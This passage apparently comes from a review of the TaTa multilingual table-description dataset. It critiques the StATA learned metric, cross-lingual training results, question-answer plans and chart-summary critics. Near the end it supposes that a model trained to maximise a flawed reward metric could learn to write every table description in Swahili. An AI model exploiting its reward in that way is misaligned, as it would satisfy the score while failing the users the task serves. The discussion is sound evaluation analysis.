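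Like chrF's, this correlation pools sentences from sources of very different quality. A metric that gave every sentence its source's average pass rate (53% for the references, 44% for mT5-XXL, and 4% and 3% for the small models) would already have a correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings. StATA's 0.66 is therefore weak evidence of how well it separates mT5-XXL's correct sentences from its incorrect ones, which is the harder and more useful task. StATA is still a large improvement on the standard metrics, which mostly missed even the easy differences between sources.

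*Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi* (Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues, 2024), a study of English chart summaries, reports correlations separately for each source of summaries. Its critic, which also works without references, converts a chart image into a table, then prompts the language model PaLM-2 to judge whether the table supports each sentence. Ten of the researchers' colleagues rated summaries of 60 charts. A summary failed if any sentence in it was unsupported.

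| Metric | Correlation, human-written summaries | Correlation, PaLM-2's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| PARENT | 0.24 | −0.30 |

These figures are rough because they come from only 60 charts, and the last column uses PaLM-2 to score its own output. They still support checking a sentence against the table, and they suggest that the correlation for a single model may be well below 0.66. They are also evidence against Haussmann's expectation that PARENT would do better on this kind of task.

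StATA's scores are hard to interpret. Gehrmann and colleagues describe the output as a probability, but some of their published averages are below zero, such as −0.04 for mT5-small trained on Arabic. These are probably raw logits. The averages also can't be read as the percentage of good sentences. The multilingual versions of mT5-XXL average between 0.55 and 0.61, while the raters passed 44% of that model's sentences.

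### Training on one language or eight

The team used StATA to compare ways of training the models. They trained one version of mT5-XXL for each language and several on all eight languages together.

Some training tables have no reference sentences and others have no values, and the versions trained on all eight languages differ in how they handle these incomplete examples. The simplest version left out tables without references. Another added a tag to every input, 1 if the table had a reference and 0 if it didn't, and trained the model to write nothing after a 0. At test time, every input was tagged 1. Two further versions used the tags and also removed some of the data.

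| Training data for mT5-XXL | chrF | StATA |
|---|---|---|
| One language per model | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Eight languages, without the tables that lack references | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Eight languages, with tags | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Tags, without the tables that lack values | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Tags, without references that share nothing with the table | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Training on eight languages instead of one doubles the StATA score but barely changes chrF. No human rated the single-language models, so the StATA result is unconfirmed here, but it is plausible. Each single-language model had at most about 900 tables to learn from, and the multilingual ones had nearly eight times as many examples, even if most were translations of the same tables. The small models scored close to zero either way.

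The differences among the multilingual versions are small. Since removing doubtful examples did not improve the results, the team released the data unfiltered.

### Whether Swahili is the best training language

Gehrmann and colleagues also studied cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task in one language and then performs it in another. They tested each single-language version of mT5-XXL on tables in all eight languages and averaged its scores. In the table below, the average for the standard metrics also includes Russian tables. The last column, derived from the paper's results, shows how often human raters passed the references in each language.

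| Training language | StATA | Standard metrics | References rated U+A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.39 | 0.17 | 69% |
| French | 0.28 | 0.15 | 57% |
| English | 0.27 | 0.14 | 53% |
| Igbo | 0.27 | 0.17 | 62% |
| Yorùbá | 0.25 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Portuguese | 0.23 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Arabic | 0.18 | 0.12 | 48% |
| Hausa | 0.18 | 0.19 | 41% |

Swahili ranks well ahead on StATA and Hausa ties for last, whereas Hausa ranks first on the standard metrics. The authors conclude that Swahili is the best language to train on, that English is far from the best, and that the standard metrics would have misled them. They attribute Swahili's lead to its shared vocabulary with English, Arabic and Portuguese and its distant relationship with Igbo and Yorùbá. However, the Swahili-trained model did about as well on Hausa tables (0.38), although Hausa belongs to a different language family.

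Another possible explanation is that the models often kept writing in their training language, whatever the language of the table. StATA might not detect this, because it has no separate check on the language of a sentence and was trained on the outputs of multilingual models, which probably wrote in the right language most of the time. This explanation is an inference from the scores, since no human rated the cross-lingual outputs and the paper doesn't report what language they were in.

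The scores fit this explanation well. On StATA, the models averaged 0.28 on tables in their training language and 0.26 on tables in other languages. It would be surprising if switching to a language with no training examples lowered quality so little. Scores on the standard metrics, which compare the output with references in the table's language, fell from 0.32 to 0.14.

The English-trained model's results on Arabic tables are especially suspicious. StATA gave it 0.32, higher than the 0.28 it got on English tables, but its average on the standard metrics was 0.04, compared with 0.28 for the Arabic-trained model. The model may have written in English, since even bad Arabic would share common letter sequences with the Arabic references, while English would share little except the digits.

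Haussmann saw something similar in smaller mT5 models, which responded to Russian tables with a mixture of the eight training languages instead of Russian, so Haussmann left the Russian test out. The evidence on mT5-XXL is more mixed. Its best multilingual version had a chrF score of 0.34 on Russian tables, not far below its 0.40 on the training languages, so it probably did write Russian much of the time. But that version had learned from eight languages that a description should match the language of its table, while a model trained on one language had no examples to learn this from.

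If the models did write in their training languages, Swahili's lead may come from the raters. The references are mostly translations of the same sentences, yet the Swahili raters passed 69% of them and the Hausa raters 41%. A metric trained on all these ratings together could learn to score Swahili sentences higher and Hausa sentences lower. Both StATA and the raters' pass rate put Swahili first and Portuguese, Arabic and Hausa in the bottom three.

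Haussmann's results show a similar pattern. On the retrained version of StATA described below, a small multilingual model scored highest in Igbo and Swahili and lowest in Hausa and Portuguese. The human raters were also most generous to the references in Igbo and Swahili and least generous in Hausa and Portuguese. Haussmann describes the Igbo result as exceptionally good, but lenient ratings could explain it.

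The paper warns about comparing human ratings across languages, and that warning should also apply to a metric trained on those ratings. The comparison between one-language and eight-language training is safer because both averages cover the same eight languages. The ranking of training languages is much less reliable. The standard metrics are no better a guide to that ranking because they barely track quality, but their disagreement with StATA doesn't show that StATA is right.

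### A second StATA and a test of question-answer plans

Haussmann's are the only later experiments on TaTa found in a short search. Haussmann tested whether a model's text would be more faithful to the table if the model first wrote a plan as questions and answers. Such plans had already made summaries more faithful to their sources.

To create the plans for training, Haussmann used a language model to split each English reference into simple statements. For each statement, another model wrote five question-answer pairs, and a program discarded faulty ones, such as those with invented numbers, and kept the one closest to the reference. One reference compares Mali, where 13% of young women are in the top third for empowerment, with the Philippines, where 81% are. Its plan pairs the answer "13%" with a question about Mali, then "81%" with a question about the Philippines. The model trained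 on these plans learned to write the plan and then the sentence.

For the other languages, Haussmann tried leaving the plans in English and translating them with Google Translate.

Human ratings were too expensive, so Haussmann had to retrain StATA to score the results. mT5-XXL was too large for the available computers, so the retrained version was based on mT5-Large, which has 1.2 billion parameters. It reached a correlation of 0.59.

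This figure isn't directly comparable with the original 0.66. Haussmann pooled the development and test ratings and split them at random, using 80% for training. Sentences about the same table, or about its translation, could therefore appear in both the training and test sets. Gehrmann and colleagues tested StATA only on tables that were not in its training data.

The table gives the average scores from Haussmann's version.

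| Model | No plan | English plan | Translated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-Small, English only | 0.513 | 0.523 | – |
| mT5-Small, eight languages | 0.552 | 0.525 | 0.542 |
| mT5-Large, eight languages | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.544 |

Plans helped slightly in English and hurt in the multilingual models. One of the two reasons Haussmann gives for the multilingual result is poor translation. Google's Swahili version of the Mali question, for example, turned "tercile" (a third of the population) into a word for an area or zone. The translations were worst in Yorùbá, with a chrF score of 0.19 against TaTa's own text, compared with 0.80 in French.

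The other reason is that the models often did not follow their plans. For a table on antenatal care in Kenya, one model's plan correctly gave 88% as the figure for 2003, but the sentence that followed mentioned 2003 without the figure and had no verb. English plans also sometimes led models to mix languages. One model put the Swahili for "29 percent of women" into the middle of an English sentence.

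The English gain of 0.01 is hard to judge without knowing the scale. Haussmann observed that scores ranged only from about 0.49 to 0.72, and put this down to a general tendency of trained metrics and the size of the model. A simpler explanation is the last step of the calculation. Haussmann trained the logit *x* to approach 0 or 1, as in the original, but then converted it with the sigmoid function:

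σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

This turns a logit of 0 into 0.50 and a logit of 1 into 0.73. Haussmann's example of a good sentence, which correctly states that 75% of married women take part in decisions about their health care, scores 0.727. A garbled sentence about malaria with an invented figure scores 0.490. A larger model would not widen this range much if its training labels were still 0 and 1.

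With the conversion undone, the English score rises from about 0.05 to 0.09 on a scale where a good sentence should get 1. Haussmann considers the gain significant because the range is so narrow, but this isn't a statistical test, and there were only 100 English test tables, so the gain could easily be chance. Even if it is real, most of the sentences were still bad.

The conversion also makes it easy to misread scores across papers. Haussmann's multilingual mT5-Small has a StATA score of 0.552, while the closest equivalent in the TaTa paper has 0.01. They are the same model with similar training, and their chrF scores are 0.32 and 0.33. Comparing the StATA scores directly would make Haussmann's small model seem nearly as good as mT5-XXL, which has 0.61. Reversing the sigmoid lowers 0.552 to about 0.21. This is still far from 0.01 because the two metrics have different base models and training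 data. Haussmann recommends retraining StATA on mT5-XXL and releasing it as a standard version. In the meantime, Haussmann has put the smaller version and its training ratings online.

### Newer models and reward models

Results on TaTa from current language models are hard to find, as are projects that use its chart screenshots. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (2023) tested PaLM, GPT-3.5 and several other models on data-to-text generation, but it used E2E, WebNLG, ToTTo and a Czech restaurant dataset rather than TaTa. It also reported BLEURT scores, which barely correlate with the human ratings on TaTa. The scores from 2022 therefore don't show how well today's models describe tables in Hausa or Igbo.

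StATA may be unsuitable for grading current models' output. If the development ratings resembled the test ratings, about two-thirds of the failed sentences in its training data came from the two small models, which mostly wrote nonsense. A current model's mistakes are more likely to be fluent sentences with a subtle error, and StATA's training data had fewer of those.

In a remark added to the 2023 version of the paper, Gehrmann and colleagues argue that as the field relies more on trained metrics such as reward models, researchers must make sure that a metric suits its task. A reward model is a network trained on human judgments to score a language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

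The comparison is apt, because StATA is built in much the same way as a reward model. A flaw in a metric can mislead people who read the results, but when the metric is used as a reward, the flaw also changes how the language model behaves. If StATA does overlook output in the wrong language and favour Swahili, a model trained to maximise its score could learn to describe every table in Swahili.

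Krichene and colleagues tried a milder form of optimisation with their English critic. Their system wrote ten summaries of each chart and chose the one with the largest share of sentences that the critic accepted. Human raters found that about 11% of the sentences in the chosen summaries were unsupported, compared with 25% when PaLM-2 wrote a single summary without the critic. This is good evidence that a metric can improve a model's output, because people checked the output after the metric had selected it. Nobody did a similar human check of the cross-lingual outputs on TaTa.
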